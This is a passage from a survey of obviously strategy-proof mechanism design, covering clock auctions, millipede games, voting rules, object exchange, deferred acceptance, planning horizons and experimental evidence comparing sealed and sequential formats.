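The ascending auction's success does not extend to two items. Bade and Gonczarowski prove that with two or more items, no function that always maximises total value and charges losers nothing is OSP, even if bidders are *additive*, meaning that they value a bundle at the sum of its items' values.

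They illustrate this with an ascending auction for a bottle of wine followed by another for a violin. Suppose the wine is worth 4 to Ann and the violin 10. When the price of the wine reaches 3, Ann stays in if she bids honestly, but she might then lose both items and gain nothing. If she drops out, she might get the violin for free and gain 10. Her choice about the wine has no effect on the violin, but someone who compares only the worst result of staying in with the best result of dropping out cannot use that fact.

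The theorem covers every protocol, not just the one in this example. The proof by Bade and Gonczarowski restricts two bidders to three carefully chosen types. Whoever moves first has an action that only one of her types takes. If the other bidder has the same type, she gains little by being honest, but for each type there is a lie that would gain her a lot against the most favourable opponent.

An organiser might settle for part of the possible value. A protocol has an *approximation factor* of α if it always achieves at least 1/α of the highest possible total. One such protocol sells all the items as a single bundle in an ascending auction. Let k be the smaller of the number of bidders and the number of items. At most k bidders receive anything in the best allocation, so the most valuable share is worth at least 1/k of the total. The auction's winner values the whole bundle at least as highly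 as anyone values that share, so the approximation factor is k.

Ron proves that no OSP protocol without randomness guarantees more, provided that bidders never pay more than their bundle is worth to them and the organiser never pays them. For five bidders and ten paintings, the guarantee is one fifth of the possible value. The limit applies to additive bidders and to *unit-demand* bidders, who have use for only one item. In both cases, sealed auctions achieve the full value in dominant strategies and are easy to compute. Ron's limit also applies to *single-minded* bidders, each of whom wants one particular bundle, if the organiser doesn't know which bundle each bidder wants. If the organiser knows the bundles and only the values are private, a factor of order √m is possible.

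Ron also found an exception for additive bidders who value each item at zero, a low amount or a high amount, where the low and high amounts are the same for everyone. The organiser prices every item at the low amount. In the first round, bidders take turns buying the items they value highly. In the second, they buy remaining items that are worth the low amount to them. They gain only from items they value highly, so they have no reason to buy anything else early, and the items go to the people who value them most.

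Ron and Schoepflin showed in *On the Power of Randomization for Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (2025) that randomness removes much of the limit. A deterministic protocol is limited because it has to question the first bidder without any information about the others. Ron and Schoepflin instead question a random sample of bidders and use the answers to set prices for the rest.

In a simple version for additive bidders, the organiser tosses a coin for each bidder. Those who get heads form a sample. They report their values and receive nothing, so they have no reason to lie. The price of each painting is the highest value reported for it. The other bidders then take turns to buy any remaining paintings that are worth more to them than the price. For each painting, there is a one-in-four chance that the person who values it most is among the buyers and the person who values it second most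 is in the sample. In that case, the painting goes to the person who values it most, so on average the protocol achieves at least a quarter of the maximum total value.

| Bidders | Best factor without randomness | Factor reached with randomness | Limit with randomness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | smaller of m and n | 4 | 8/7 |
| Unit-demand | smaller of m and n | e, about 2.72 | 8/7 |
| Single-minded, identical items, private quantities | smaller of m and n | 400 | 6/5 |

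The randomised factors refer to average total value, so the limit of 8/7 means that no protocol of this kind can guarantee more than 87.5% of the possible value on average. Every random draw gives a protocol in which honesty is obviously dominant, so bidders never have to consider probabilities. The gap between the factors Ron and Schoepflin achieve and those they rule out is wide, especially in the last row. For two bidders and two items, they achieve a factor of 4/3, compared with 2 without randomness. They leave open whether any constant factor is possible for the broader class of bidders who value an extra item less the more they already have.

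### Taking a guaranteed outcome or passing

In a clock auction, an agent chooses between a fixed fallback and an option that gets worse. Ashlagi and Gonczarowski observed in *Stable matching mechanisms are not obviously strategy-proof* (2015) that this pattern reverses without money. In the protocols they studied, an agent's guaranteed options improve as she waits.

Suppose Ann and Ben will each get one of three paintings: a landscape, a portrait and a still life. The organiser first offers Ann the landscape. If she takes it, Ben chooses between the other two. If she passes, Ben can take the portrait, take the still life, or pass.

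- If Ben takes one of them, Ann chooses between the landscape and the other.
- If Ben passes too, he gets the landscape and Ann chooses between the portrait and the still life.

If Ann likes the portrait best, passing is obviously best for her. At worst, Ben takes the portrait and the organiser then offers her the landscape again.

Pycia and Troyan (2023), in *A Theory of Simplicity in Games and Mechanism Design*, call such protocols *millipede games*. They satisfy three conditions:

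- Any random draw takes place at the start.
- On her turn, an agent has at most one action that leaves her own result open, which is to pass. Each of her other actions guarantees her a particular result and ends her part in the game.
- Suppose that, by the time an agent moves again, she can no longer get some result that nobody has ever offered her. She must then be able to take anything she could have taken on an earlier turn.

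The honest strategy is to pass until one's favourite among the results still possible is offered, and then to take it. The third condition makes passing safe. In the example, it requires that Ann can have the landscape once the portrait has gone.

Pycia and Troyan prove that every millipede game makes this strategy obviously dominant, and that every OSP protocol without money is equivalent to a millipede game if agents could have any strict ranking of the results that matter to them. The second proof shows why an agent needs only one way of passing. If she had two, obvious dominance would imply that she could secure the best result still open to her after at least one of them, so the organiser can let her take that result immediately instead.

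Some games that pass the obviousness test are very long. In one with two agents and 100 objects, an agent who passes up her second-favourite object in the hope of getting her favourite may wait dozens of turns before the organiser offers her either.

### Votes

In a vote, everyone gets the same outcome, so a voter who takes a guaranteed result decides for all. If voters can have any strict ranking, Pycia and Troyan's theorem implies that a vote meets the obviousness test only if either the first voter chooses the outcome from a fixed list or only two outcomes are possible. With two outcomes, the organiser goes from voter to voter, and each can impose one particular option or pass. If all the others pass, the last voter chooses between the two.

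A rule that adopts a proposal only if everyone supports it passes the test, because the organiser can ask each voter in turn whether to block it. A rule that requires a smaller majority fails when there are at least three voters, because the first voter can't pass or block the proposal alone.

More is possible when options lie on a scale, as tax rates do, and voters prefer those closer to their peak. The millipede theorem does not apply to these *single-peaked* preferences because voters cannot rank the options in any order. Median voting is strategy-proof for such preferences, but Bade and Gonczarowski show that it is not OSP with three or more voters. Suppose Ann answers first and wants 5%. Honesty is not obviously better for her than lying, because the others might all want 9% and get it if she is honest, or all want 5% and get it if she lies.

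The rule that adopts the lowest peak passes. The organiser starts at the lowest possible rate and raises it a point at a time, asking every voter at each rate whether to stop there. The process ends at the first rate where someone says yes. A voter who wants 5% gains nothing by stopping at 3%, because if she waits until 5%, the result will be 3% at worst and otherwise closer to her peak. The rule that adopts the highest peak also passes, using the same procedure with falling rates. Bade and Gonczarowski show that these are the only two rules of the form "adopt the kth-lowest peak" that pass.

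A median rule can pass the obviousness test if a fixed rate replaces one of the voters. Suppose the tax is the median of Ann's peak, Ben's peak and 6%. The organiser asks Ann whether she wants 6%, less or more. If she wants 6%, the tax is 6%. If she wants more, the rate rises from 6% until either of them stops it. Suppose Ann's peak is 9%. If Ben's is 4%, he stops the rate at 6%. If his is 7%, he stops it at 7%, and if his is 11%, Ann stops it at 9%. If Ann wants less than 6%, the rate falls instead.

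This is the simplest case of what Bade and Gonczarowski call a *dictatorship with safeguards against extremism*. Ann can impose any rate in a central range, say 4% to 8%. If she wants a higher rate, the rate rises from 8%, and she can stop it at any point. Each other voter can also stop it once it reaches a threshold set for that voter, so more people gain this right as the rate becomes more extreme. Similar rules apply below 4%.

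Bade and Gonczarowski prove that on a scale of whole numbers, these are the only OSP rules that adopt a peak whenever all voters share it, apart from variants in which a voter can ask others to decide between two neighbouring rates. All of them are efficient, meaning that no other rate would be better for some voters without being worse for others.

### Assigning and exchanging objects

*Serial dictatorship*, in which people choose objects one after another, passes because each person simply takes her favourite of what is left. The same rule fails if everyone submits a ranked list in advance. If Ann is third in line, an honest list might get her only her third choice, while a list with her top two choices swapped might get her the second. Whenever the swapped list gets her the second choice, the honest list would do at least as well, but Ann needs contingent reasoning to see this.

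Top trading cycles, in which people trade objects they already own, fails with three or more people. In Li's example, Ann, Ben and Cleo own objects A, B and C. Each prefers both other objects to their own, and the organiser does not know which they like best. Suppose Ann answers first and prefers B to C. If she is honest, Ben and Cleo might want each other's objects and trade, leaving her with A. If she claims to prefer C, Cleo might want A, and Ann would get C. Since she prefers C to A, honesty is not obviously best. The same is true for Ben and Cleo, so nobody can answer first.

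The result is different if the objects start without owners and each has a priority list of people instead. Each object then points to the person highest on its list who is still waiting, and people can trade the objects that point to them. Bade and Gonczarowski cite Peter Troyan's theorem that this version is OSP exactly when the objects never point to more than two people at once. The example with Ann, Ben and three paintings works this way.

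Pycia and Troyan's first draft claimed that trade between at most two owners at a time covers every efficient OSP assignment. Bade and Gonczarowski found a counterexample. Suppose Ann can take A, B or C and declines all three, so she must want D, the only other object. The organiser can reserve D for her unless one particular rival takes it, and can meanwhile let two other people trade. Bade and Gonczarowski call Ann a *lurker*. If the rival takes D, Ann can again choose from A, B and C. If someone takes A, B or C first, Ann gets D. Bade and Gonczarowski characterise all the efficient OSP assignments by allowing for lurkers.

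Jinpeng Ma proved that when people start with objects of their own and can have any strict ranking of the objects, top trading cycles is the only strategy-proof rule that is efficient and leaves nobody worse off than before. Top trading cycles isn't OSP, so no OSP rule has both properties, even if it uses lurkers.

Single-peaked preferences again allow more procedures to pass the test. Suppose each person owns a house of a different size and prefers houses closer to her ideal size. Sophie Bade's *Crawler* goes through the houses from smallest to largest and stops at the first owner whose favourite is no larger than her own house. She leaves with her favourite. If it belonged to someone else, that owner and everyone between the two move up one house. The procedure then repeats. Someone who says she wants a larger house takes no risk, because she either keeps her present house or moves up towards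 her favourite.

In *Equity in Obviously Strategy-Proof Exchange*, Liu and Zeng (2025) examine how such rules fall short on fairness. Suppose Ann owns a small house, Ben a medium one and Cleo a large one. Ann and Ben most want the large house, and Cleo most wants the small one. Under top trading cycles, Ann and Cleo swap. Under Crawler, Cleo gets the small house, Ann gets the medium one and Ben gets the large one, although nobody most wanted Ben's house. Liu and Zeng prove that when exactly two people own a house that someone else likes best, as Ann and Cleo do here, no efficient OSP rule that leaves nobody worse off can always give both owners their favourites if there are four or more people. Their new rule, *Designator*, always gives at least one of the two owners their favourite.

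They also show that the restriction to single-peaked preferences is hard to avoid. Suppose the organiser makes the modest requirement that a person whose house is everybody else's favourite gets her own favourite. When the set of possible preferences is sufficiently varied, an efficient OSP rule can meet this requirement and leave nobody worse off only if all the preferences in the set are single-peaked.

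### Stable matching

When students apply to schools that rank them by fixed priorities, organisers often want a *stable* matching, in which no student prefers another school that would rather have her than a student it has admitted. *Deferred acceptance* finds such a matching. Each student applies to her favourite school, and each school provisionally keeps the applicant with the highest priority and rejects the rest. Rejected students apply to their next choice until there are no more rejections. Deferred acceptance is the only stable rule that is strategy-proof for students.

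Ashlagi and Gonczarowski prove that it is not OSP in general. Their example has three students and three schools with one place each. The schools' priorities are public:

| School | First priority | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oak | Ann | Ben | Cleo |
| Park | Ben | Cleo | Ann |
| River | Cleo | Ann | Ben |

Each student has one of two possible rankings:

| Student | One possible ranking | The other possible ranking |
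|---|---|---|
| Ann | River, Park, Oak | Park, Oak, River |
| Ben | Oak, River, Park | River, Park, Oak |
| Cleo | Park, Oak, River | Oak, River, Park |

Suppose Ann answers first and her true ranking is Park, Oak, River.

1. If she is honest, Ben might prefer River and Cleo might prefer Park. Ann and Cleo both apply to Park, which keeps Cleo. Ann ends up at Oak, her second choice.
2. If she claims to prefer River, Ben and Cleo might both prefer Oak. Oak keeps Ben, so Cleo applies to River, which rejects Ann in her favour. Ann then applies to Park and gets in. Park is her true favourite.

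The worst result of honesty is therefore worse than the best result of the lie. The example is symmetric, so Ben and Cleo face the same problem, and nobody can answer first. Allowing more rankings doesn't help, by the pruning principle.

A larger market fails the test if just three students and three schools in it show the same pattern. If schools draw their priorities at random, a big market almost certainly contains the pattern. Ashlagi and Gonczarowski suggest that there may be no way to explain deferred acceptance that makes it obvious that honest reporting is the best strategy, so organisers of stable matchings need participants to trust their advice.

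Deferred acceptance is OSP when schools largely agree on how to rank students. If their rankings are identical, it reduces to serial dictatorship. Ashlagi and Gonczarowski show that it is also OSP when students can be divided into groups of one or two that all schools rank in the same order, with disagreement only about the order within a pair. The organiser then handles one group at a time, and a pair can choose much as Ann and Ben did with the three paintings.

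Thomas (2020), in *Classification of Priorities Such That Deferred Acceptance is Obviously Strategyproof*, determined exactly which priorities have this property. The only addition to the cases already known is a pattern in which all schools but two rank students identically, and those two differ from the rest only by swapping adjacent students. With six students, for example, most schools might use the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, while one uses 1, 3, 2, 5, 4, 6 and another uses 2, 1, 4, 3, 6, 5.

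In an OSP protocol for deferred acceptance, no student needs to act more than twice. A school can rarely promise a place to a student who is not at the top of its list, because someone with higher priority may apply later. In top trading cycles, however, a student can be sure of any school that points to her, and the organiser can add to her guaranteed choices over many turns.

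## Agents who plan badly, and functions that fail the test

A protocol can pass the obviousness test and still be very hard to play. If White can force a win from some position in chess, the winning strategy is obviously dominant, because its worst result is a win and no other move can lead to anything better. Yet Li notes that chess players often miss such wins, even in positions that computers have solved. An agent with an obviously dominant strategy doesn't need to reason case by case about what the others will do, but the definition assumes that she can plan all her own later moves.

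Majority voting and deferred acceptance fail the test, so an organiser who wants to use either needs a weaker standard or a better way to explain the rules.

### Planning only a few moves ahead

Pycia and Troyan give each agent a *planning horizon*, which consists of those of her own information sets that she plans for when it is her turn. She may make a new plan at her next turn. Her plan is *simply dominant* if its worst result is at least as good as the best result of acting differently now. The worst result allows for anything the others might do and anything she might do at turns outside her horizon.

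Three horizons matter most:

- If she plans for all her later turns, simple dominance is the same as obvious dominance.
- If she plans for this turn and her next one, a protocol that gives every agent a simply dominant plan at each turn is *one-step simple*.
- If she plans only for this turn, such a protocol is *strongly obviously strategy-proof* (SOSP).

A shorter horizon makes the test stricter, because the agent has to allow for more of her own possible mistakes.

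The ascending auction is one-step simple. Suppose the painting is worth 40 to Ann and the price is 30. She can plan to stay in now and quit at the next price. She might win at 30, and at worst she gets nothing, the same as if she quit now. When the price reaches 31, she makes the same kind of plan. Her plans contradict one another, but she still makes the right choice at every price up to 40.

The auction is not SOSP. If Ann can't count on herself to quit later, staying in at 30 could end with her paying 60. Quitting is not simply dominant either, since she might have won at 30.

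### A short protocol that asks for too much planning

Suppose Ann and Ben will each get one of three paintings, under these rules:

1. Ann can take the landscape, in which case Ben chooses between the other two, or she can pass.
2. Ben can take the landscape, in which case Ann chooses between the other two, or he can pass.
3. Ann can take the portrait, in which case Ben chooses between the other two, or she can pass.
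4. Ben takes any of the three paintings, and Ann chooses between the remaining two.

Ann likes the still life best, then the landscape, then the portrait. Passing at step 1 is obviously dominant for her. If Ben then takes the landscape, she gets the still life. If he passes, she can pass again, and at step 4 she gets the still life, or the landscape if Ben takes the still life. Her worst result from passing is therefore the landscape, which she would also get by taking it now. The protocol also passes the test for her other rankings and for Ben.

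Now suppose Ann can plan only one turn ahead. If Ben passes at step 2, her next turn is at step 3, where she can take the portrait, her least favourite painting, or pass. If she plans to pass, she can't yet plan the choice she will make after step 4, so she has to allow for ending up with the portrait anyway. Passing at step 1 could therefore leave her worse off than taking the landscape, but taking the landscape could mean missing out on the still life. She has no simply dominant plan, so the protocol is not one-step simple.

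The organiser can repair this protocol by offering Ann the landscape and the portrait together at the start and then letting Ben choose. The outcomes stay the same, and Ann needs to plan only one turn ahead. Such a repair is not always possible. For every k, Pycia and Troyan construct a social choice function with a protocol that agents can play correctly if they plan k + 1 turns ahead, but with no protocol that they can play correctly if they plan only k turns ahead.

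### What survives the stricter standards

When agents care only about money and whether they are in or out, every OSP function has a one-step simple protocol. This follows from Pycia and Troyan's proof that every personal-clock auction is one-step simple.

Without money, the standard removes the very long millipede games described earlier. The millipede games that survive are *monotonic*, meaning that if an agent passes, at her next turn she can take either everything she could have taken before or everything that was possible but not yet on offer. This makes the rules easier to explain, since the organiser can tell each agent what she may take now and what she is assured of at her next turn.

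Under SOSP, each agent makes essentially one choice that matters to her. If at least three results are worth considering, she picks one from a menu and gets it. In a sale, this means *posted prices*, where the seller offers Ann the painting at a fixed price and, if she refuses, offers it to Ben, perhaps at another price. When people choose objects, it means a *priority mechanism*, in which they choose in turn. If only two results are possible, an agent may also pass and leave the decision to others, so SOSP still allows the vote in which anyone can block a proposal.

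Posted prices can misallocate the painting. At a price of 50, Ann, who values it at 60, can buy it even though Ben values it at 90. Pycia and Troyan find that in settings with payments, SOSP generally rules out both efficiency and maximum revenue. Priority mechanisms, by contrast, are efficient.

*Active systems theory*, a research tradition that developed in parallel with mechanism design, studied short planning horizons before economists did. It has dealt with them since the 1980s, according to *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026).

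These standards don't capture every kind of difficulty. Zhang (2026), in *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement*, points out that a Sudoku puzzle with a unique solution is SOSP. There is no other player and no chance, so the correct grid is at least as good as any other, but it is hard to find. Zhang also gives an easy game that fails even the OSP test. Two players each pick a whole number from 0 to 10, and each receives her own number plus 20 times the other's. Picking 10 is plainly best, because each increase of 1 in a player's number adds 1 to her payoff. The game still fails the test because picking 10 could bring in as little as 10, while picking 0 could bring in as much as 200.

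Zhang therefore proposes comparing each strategy only with its neighbours, such as bids a dollar higher or lower. In a sealed second-price auction, two neighbouring bids give different results in only one case, and a bidder who keeps moving to the better neighbour ends up at her dominant bid. On this view, some sealed mechanisms that fail the obviousness test are simpler than that failure implies.

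### Reasoning case by case about some people only

If a function fails the test, the organiser can require agents to do a little contingent reasoning instead of none. In *Obvious Strategy-proofness with Respect to a Partition*, Arribillaga, Massó and Neme (2024) divide the agents into groups. For each combination of strategies that the others in her group might use, an agent compares the worst result of honesty with the best result of departing from it, over everything that people outside the group might do. This standard is ordinary strategy-proofness when everyone is in one group, and obvious strategy-proofness when each agent is in a group alone.

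A majority vote among Ann, Ben and Cleo fails the OSP test, but it passes if Ann and Ben form a group. They vote simultaneously, and Cleo votes only if they disagree. Suppose Ann supports the proposal:

| Ben's vote | Ann votes yes | Ann votes no |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Adopted | Cleo decides |
| No | Cleo decides | Rejected |

In each row, the worst result of voting yes is at least as good as the best result of voting no. Ann would have to mix the rows to fear that an honest vote will fail where a dishonest one would succeed. The same holds for Ben, and Cleo decides when her turn comes.

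Longer votes can work the same way. Each group has a quota, and its members vote simultaneously. If the yes votes exceed the quota, the proposal is adopted, and if they fall short, it is rejected. If they equal the quota, the next group votes, or the proposal is rejected if no group remains. Arribillaga and colleagues show that honesty is obviously dominant with respect to the groups in every such vote, and that merging groups preserves this property because it only lets agents distinguish more cases.

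Their justification is that people in the same group may talk beforehand and form a shared idea of what each will do. That seems reasonable for a committee whose members know one another. But the organiser still has to guess which people can reason about which others, and a wrong guess removes the guarantee.

### Ruling out only the obvious lies

A more permissive approach accepts that some lies pay, as long as agents are unlikely to notice them. Peter Troyan and Thayer Morrill call a direct mechanism *not obviously manipulable* (NOM) if no lie has a better best case or a better worst case than honesty. For every true type θ₁ and false report r₁ of Ann's,

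max { u₁(f(θ₁, r₂), θ₁) } ≥ max { u₁(f(r₁, r₂), θ₁) } and

min { u₁(f(θ₁, r₂), θ₁) } ≥ min { u₁(f(r₁, r₂), θ₁) },

where r₂ ranges over all of Ben's reports and f includes any payments. Unlike obvious dominance, NOM compares like with like, and it is weaker than strategy-proofness.

The third-price auction shows the difference. Suppose the painting is worth 40 to Ann and the other two bids are 45 and 20. She loses if she bids honestly but wins at a price of 20 if she bids 50, so the auction is not strategy-proof. It is still NOM, because the best case of any bid is to win for nothing, and Ann can't lose money by bidding honestly. She could by bidding 50, if the other two both bid 48.

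The *Boston mechanism* for school choice fails the test. Each school first admits students who ranked it first, using its priorities only to choose among them. Suppose Ann has top priority at her second-choice school. If she ranks honestly, both that school and her favourite may fill up in the first round without her. If she ranks her second choice first, she is sure of a place there, so her worst possible outcome is better when she lies.

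Troyan and Morrill left open whether sequential protocols could implement more functions than direct mechanisms under this standard. Archbold, de Keijzer and Ventre (2023), in *Non-Obvious Manipulability in Extensive-Form Mechanisms*, apply the two comparisons at every turn, using only the results still possible. They prove that the revelation principle holds in two settings with payments:

- Each agent's type is a single number, and her welfare is that number times the amount she receives, minus her payment.
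- There are only two agents, and one of them has only two possible types.

The proof for the first setting shows why NOM behaves differently from obvious dominance. A protocol can be made NOM with suitable payments exactly when, at each of an agent's turns, one can pick for each of her types an amount that type might still receive, with higher types getting at least as much as lower ones. Collecting all the reports at the start can only add to the possible amounts, so the old choices remain available. Under obvious dominance, those extra possibilities can make the protocol fail.

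It is not known whether the principle holds for richer types, such as separate values for several items. For these types, an organiser who finds the direct mechanism obviously manipulable cannot yet conclude that every sequential protocol is too.

Requiring only the weaker standard can make other goals achievable. Archbold and colleagues cite work by Josué Ortega and Erel Segal-Halevi on dividing a cake, where strategy-proofness conflicts with giving everyone a proportional share but NOM does not. *Egalitarian-equivalent and strategy-proof mechanisms in homogeneous multi-object allocation problems* (2025) identifies the NOM mechanisms among a class of efficient and fair rules for allocating identical objects.

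### Explaining a sealed mechanism by its menu

An organiser can also keep the direct mechanism and change only the explanation. An agent's *menu* is the set of results she could get, given what the others have reported. Gonczarowski, Heffetz and Thomas (2022), in *Strategyproofness-Exposing Descriptions of Matching Mechanisms*, propose describing a mechanism to one agent at a time, in two steps. The first uses only the other agents' reports to work out her menu. The second gives her the result on the menu that she ranked highest. She can't change the menu, and an honest ranking gets her the best result on it, so she has no reason to lie.

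In deferred acceptance, it is hard to describe Ann's menu without running the whole procedure again for every school. Gonczarowski and colleagues found a short way to do it, which is to leave Ann out and run deferred acceptance with the schools making the offers. Her menu is every school that ranks her above the student it gets in this match, plus any school left empty.

In the earlier example with three schools, Ann prefers Park, then Oak, then River, and honesty could lead to Oak while a lie could lead to Park. The menus show what happens in those two cases:

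| Rankings of the others | Match without Ann | Ann's menu | Ann's place if honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben: River, Park, Oak. Cleo: Park, Oak, River | Ben at River, Cleo at Park | Oak, River | Oak |
| Ben and Cleo: Oak, River, Park | Ben at Oak, Cleo at River | Oak, Park | Park |

If Ann reports honestly and gets only Oak, Park is not on her menu, so no lie could have got her in. The mechanism still fails the obviousness test, because Ann has to hold the menu fixed while she compares reports, but the description makes this much easier.

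In top trading cycles, the organiser first carries out all the trades that don't involve Ann, and she then gets her favourite of what is left. The order of trades doesn't affect the result, so this is the usual procedure with her trade postponed as long as possible. The organiser can then work out everyone else's result.

Gonczarowski and colleagues prove that nothing similar is possible for deferred acceptance. The usual description goes down each student's list from the top and tracks one tentative match. Any description that also goes down the lists, produces the full match and contains a menu step for one student needs far more memory, about enough to track as many matches as there are students. Students who hear the menu description must therefore either trust that it gives the same result as the official procedure or follow a separate proof. Experiments have tested whether such descriptions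 change behaviour.

### When a confusing mechanism pays

All these approaches assume that the organiser gains by making the right choice easy to see. Jiangtao Li and Dworczak (2024) question that assumption in *Are Simple Mechanisms Optimal when Agents are Unsophisticated?* (Shengwu Li, who defined obvious dominance, is a different author.) They suppose that agents avoid any strategy that another strategy obviously dominates, but make no assumption about how agents choose among the rest. A mechanism is *simple* if ruling out the dominated strategies leaves each type with only one strategy, or with several that are equally good, and *complex* otherwise.

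In their main example, a trading platform wants to maximise its profit. Ann and Ben can each buy or sell one unit of an asset, and may sell without owning one. The asset is worth 0 or 2/3 to Ann, and 1/3 or 1 to Ben. The platform can't keep any units itself, and it charges the buyer a fee of 1/3 on top of the price. The best OSP mechanism has two steps:

1. The platform asks Ann whether she will sell at a price of 0. If she says yes, Ben buys.
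2. If she says no, the platform asks Ben whether he will sell at 1/3. If he says yes, Ann buys. If he says no, there is no trade.

If Ann's value is 0, accepting the offer to sell at 0 is obviously dominant. She gains nothing by accepting, but she can't do better by refusing, since she will then either pay 2/3 for something worthless to her or not trade. If her value is 2/3, refusing is obviously dominant. Ben accepts at step 2 if his value is 1/3 and refuses if it is 1. The platform earns nothing if the values are 2/3 and 1, which happens with probability 2/5, and 1/3 otherwise, so its expected profit is 3/5 × 1/3 = 1/5.

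Li and Dworczak then add a third step. If Ben refuses, the platform asks Ann whether she will sell at 2/3, in which case Ben pays 1 including the fee. When Ann's value is 0, she no longer has an obviously dominant strategy. Accepting the first offer gives her 0, while refusing it gives her −2/3 if Ben sells to her and 2/3 if he doesn't. But trade takes place whatever she decides:

| Ann's value | Ben's value | Probability | Best OSP mechanism | With the third step |
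|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 2/5 | Ann sells | Ann sells if she accepts at step 1, otherwise Ben sells |
| 0 | 1 | 1/10 | Ann sells | Ann sells, at 0 or at 2/3 |
| 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/10 | Ben sells | Ben sells |
| 2/3 | 1 | 2/5 | No trade | Ann sells at 2/3 |

The platform now earns 1/3 for certain. No OSP mechanism can match this. The results on gradual revelation show that the platform needs to consider only protocols in which one trader answers a yes-or-no question and then the other trader does the same. The conditions for obvious dominance are then linear in the trades and payments, and solving the resulting linear programme gives a maximum of 1/5. The obstacle is the last row of the table, because if Ann could sell at a good price there, she might also gain by refusing the first offer when her value is 0, and accepting would no longer be obviously dominant.

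More generally, a simple mechanism must leave no type confused, and accommodating one awkward type can restrict what happens to all the others. Li and Dworczak give an example in which two voters, Ann and Ben, face options a, b and c, and the designer cares about the worse-off voter and dislikes risk. The best OSP rule for this designer makes one voter a dictator. The designer does better by letting Ann choose one of the lists {a}, {b} and {a, c} and then letting Ben pick an option from it. Ann is unsure which list to choose under only one of her six possible rankings, c first and a last, and the designer gains whichever she chooses.

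The natural objection is that the organiser can no longer predict behaviour. Li gives predictability as one of the main reasons to want simple mechanisms, and mentions Li and Dworczak's paper as a formal critique of that reason. In the trading example, the platform can predict its profit but not who will sell to whom when the values are 0 and 1/3. Predicting profit is enough for a platform that cares only about profit, but an organiser implementing a social choice function needs to know the outcome for each profile of types, which this mechanism does not determine.

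Ann also loses from her confusion. When her value is 0, Ben's is 1/3 with probability 4/5, so she loses 0.4 on average by refusing the first offer. The platform's gain depends on holding her to the purchase. Li and Dworczak show that no complex mechanism can guarantee the platform more than 1/5 if every strategy an agent might reasonably choose has to be recognisably at least as good as staying out.

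For a seller with one item, they find that under standard assumptions no complex auction guarantees more revenue than the best ascending auction, even if bidders cannot walk away partway through. But the seller may earn more by letting bidders jump to a higher price. Suppose the painting is worth 60 to Ann and the price is 20. Jumping to 40 could win her the painting and a gain of 20, while waiting could leave her with nothing, so she might jump if she doesn't reason case by case. If nobody jumps, the seller loses nothing, and if somebody does, expected revenue rises. With a single buyer, the seller has fewer ways to gain from complexity. If one posted price is uniquely the best simple mechanism and the buyer is always free to walk away, any complex mechanism that sometimes earns more must also sometimes earn less.

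## Sealed or sequential: how people behave in experiments

Honesty is a dominant strategy in both the sealed second-price auction and the ascending auction, but it is obviously dominant only in the ascending one. Subjects in experiments bid far more honestly in the ascending auction, though later experiments suggest that obviousness explains only a small part of the difference.

Outside a laboratory, an observer rarely knows what an item is worth to a bidder and so cannot tell an honest bid from a false one. Experimenters therefore assign each subject a value for a prize and pay the winner that value minus the price. Kagel, Harstad and Levin did this in 1987, and each subject played 30 auctions of one format. Li reports that the price equalled the second-highest value, as it would under honest bidding, in 76% of the ascending auctions but in no more than 20% of the sealed ones. But only two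 groups of subjects played each format, and auctions played by the same people are not independent observations.

### Li's three pairs of mechanisms

Li ran a much larger test in 2015 with 144 students at Ohio State University, in 36 groups of four that stayed together throughout. It compared a sealed and a sequential version of three rules:

- In the standard auction, a subject's value was the sum of a group amount between $10 and $110 and a private amount between $0 and $20. She knew only the total. In the sealed version, everyone had 90 seconds to enter a bid. In the sequential version, a price clock rose, and subjects chose when to quit and could see how many bidders remained.
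- The "plus-X" auction added an unfamiliar twist. The computer drew an amount X between $0 and $3 and revealed it only afterwards. The highest bidder won only by beating the second-highest bid by more than X, and then paid that bid plus X. On the clock, the price rose by a further X after the second-last bidder had quit.
- In the serial dictatorship, the prizes were four sums of money between $0 and $1.25. Subjects either submitted ranked lists or took turns to pick from the prizes that were left.

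Each group played ten rounds of the standard auction and ten of the plus-X auction in one format, followed by ten serial dictatorships in a newly drawn format. Eighteen groups played each game in each format. Subjects saw the results after every round, and the instructions did not recommend a strategy. Subjects received $20 plus their net profit from all rounds, with a minimum of $20, and earned $37.54 on average.

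For the auctions, Li measured the gap between the second-highest bid and the second-highest value. For the serial dictatorships, Li measured the share of games that ended differently than they would have under honest play. Standard errors are in brackets and are calculated with each group as one observation.

| Rule and measure | Rounds | Sealed | Sequential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard auction, average error | 1–5 | $8.04 (1.25) | $3.19 (1.05) |
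| | 6–10 | $4.99 (1.18) | $1.77 (0.33) |
| Plus-X auction, average error | 1–5 | $3.99 (0.60) | $1.83 (0.41) |
| | 6–10 | $3.69 (0.87) | $1.29 (0.33) |
| Serial dictatorship, games with a different outcome | 1–5 | 43.3% (7.3) | 7.8% (3.3) |
| | 6–10 | 28.9% (5.2) | 6.7% (3.2) |

All six differences are statistically significant (p < 0.02). They are also large compared with the stakes, since the winner of a standard auction could expect to gain only about $4 if everyone was honest. Practice reduced the errors in the sealed standard auction, but after five rounds the sealed bidders still made larger errors than the clock bidders had made at the start.

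In the sealed serial dictatorship, 29% of the lists contained an error. The most common error was swapping the two best prizes, the same lie that makes the sealed version fail the obviousness test.

Small stakes and repeated play do not explain the result. Li later had 404 new subjects play a single serial dictatorship with prizes of up to $15. The outcome differed from the one honest play would have produced in 40% of the sealed games and 8% of the sequential ones. Subjects in the sealed games who ranked the prizes incorrectly lost $2.30 on average.

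The experiment shows that changing the format changes behaviour even when the rule stays the same. It cannot show that obviousness is the reason, because bidders in the clock auction, unlike those in the sealed one, watch a price rise, decide as it rises, and see others quit. Brown, Stephenson and Velez (2024) point out in *Testing the simplicity of strategy-proof mechanisms* that the serial dictatorship is not an ideal test either. A subject who picks from the remaining prizes faces no uncertainty and only has to take the largest sum on the screen.

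### Taking the clock auction apart

Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch repeated Li's auctions in an experiment published in 2022 and added formats between the sealed auction and the clock auction. In their *passive clock*, subjects submit sealed bids and then watch a price clock rise and remove each bidder at the price she bid. Nobody can act once the clock starts, so the game is the same as the sealed auction and honesty is not obviously dominant. In another format, subjects bid live on the clock without seeing when others quit, which is enough to make honesty obviously dominant.

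Zhang reviews the results. The table divides the total reduction in deviations from honest bidding, from the sealed auction to the full ascending auction, into three steps:

| Change | Does honesty become obviously dominant? | Share of the total reduction |
|---|---|---|
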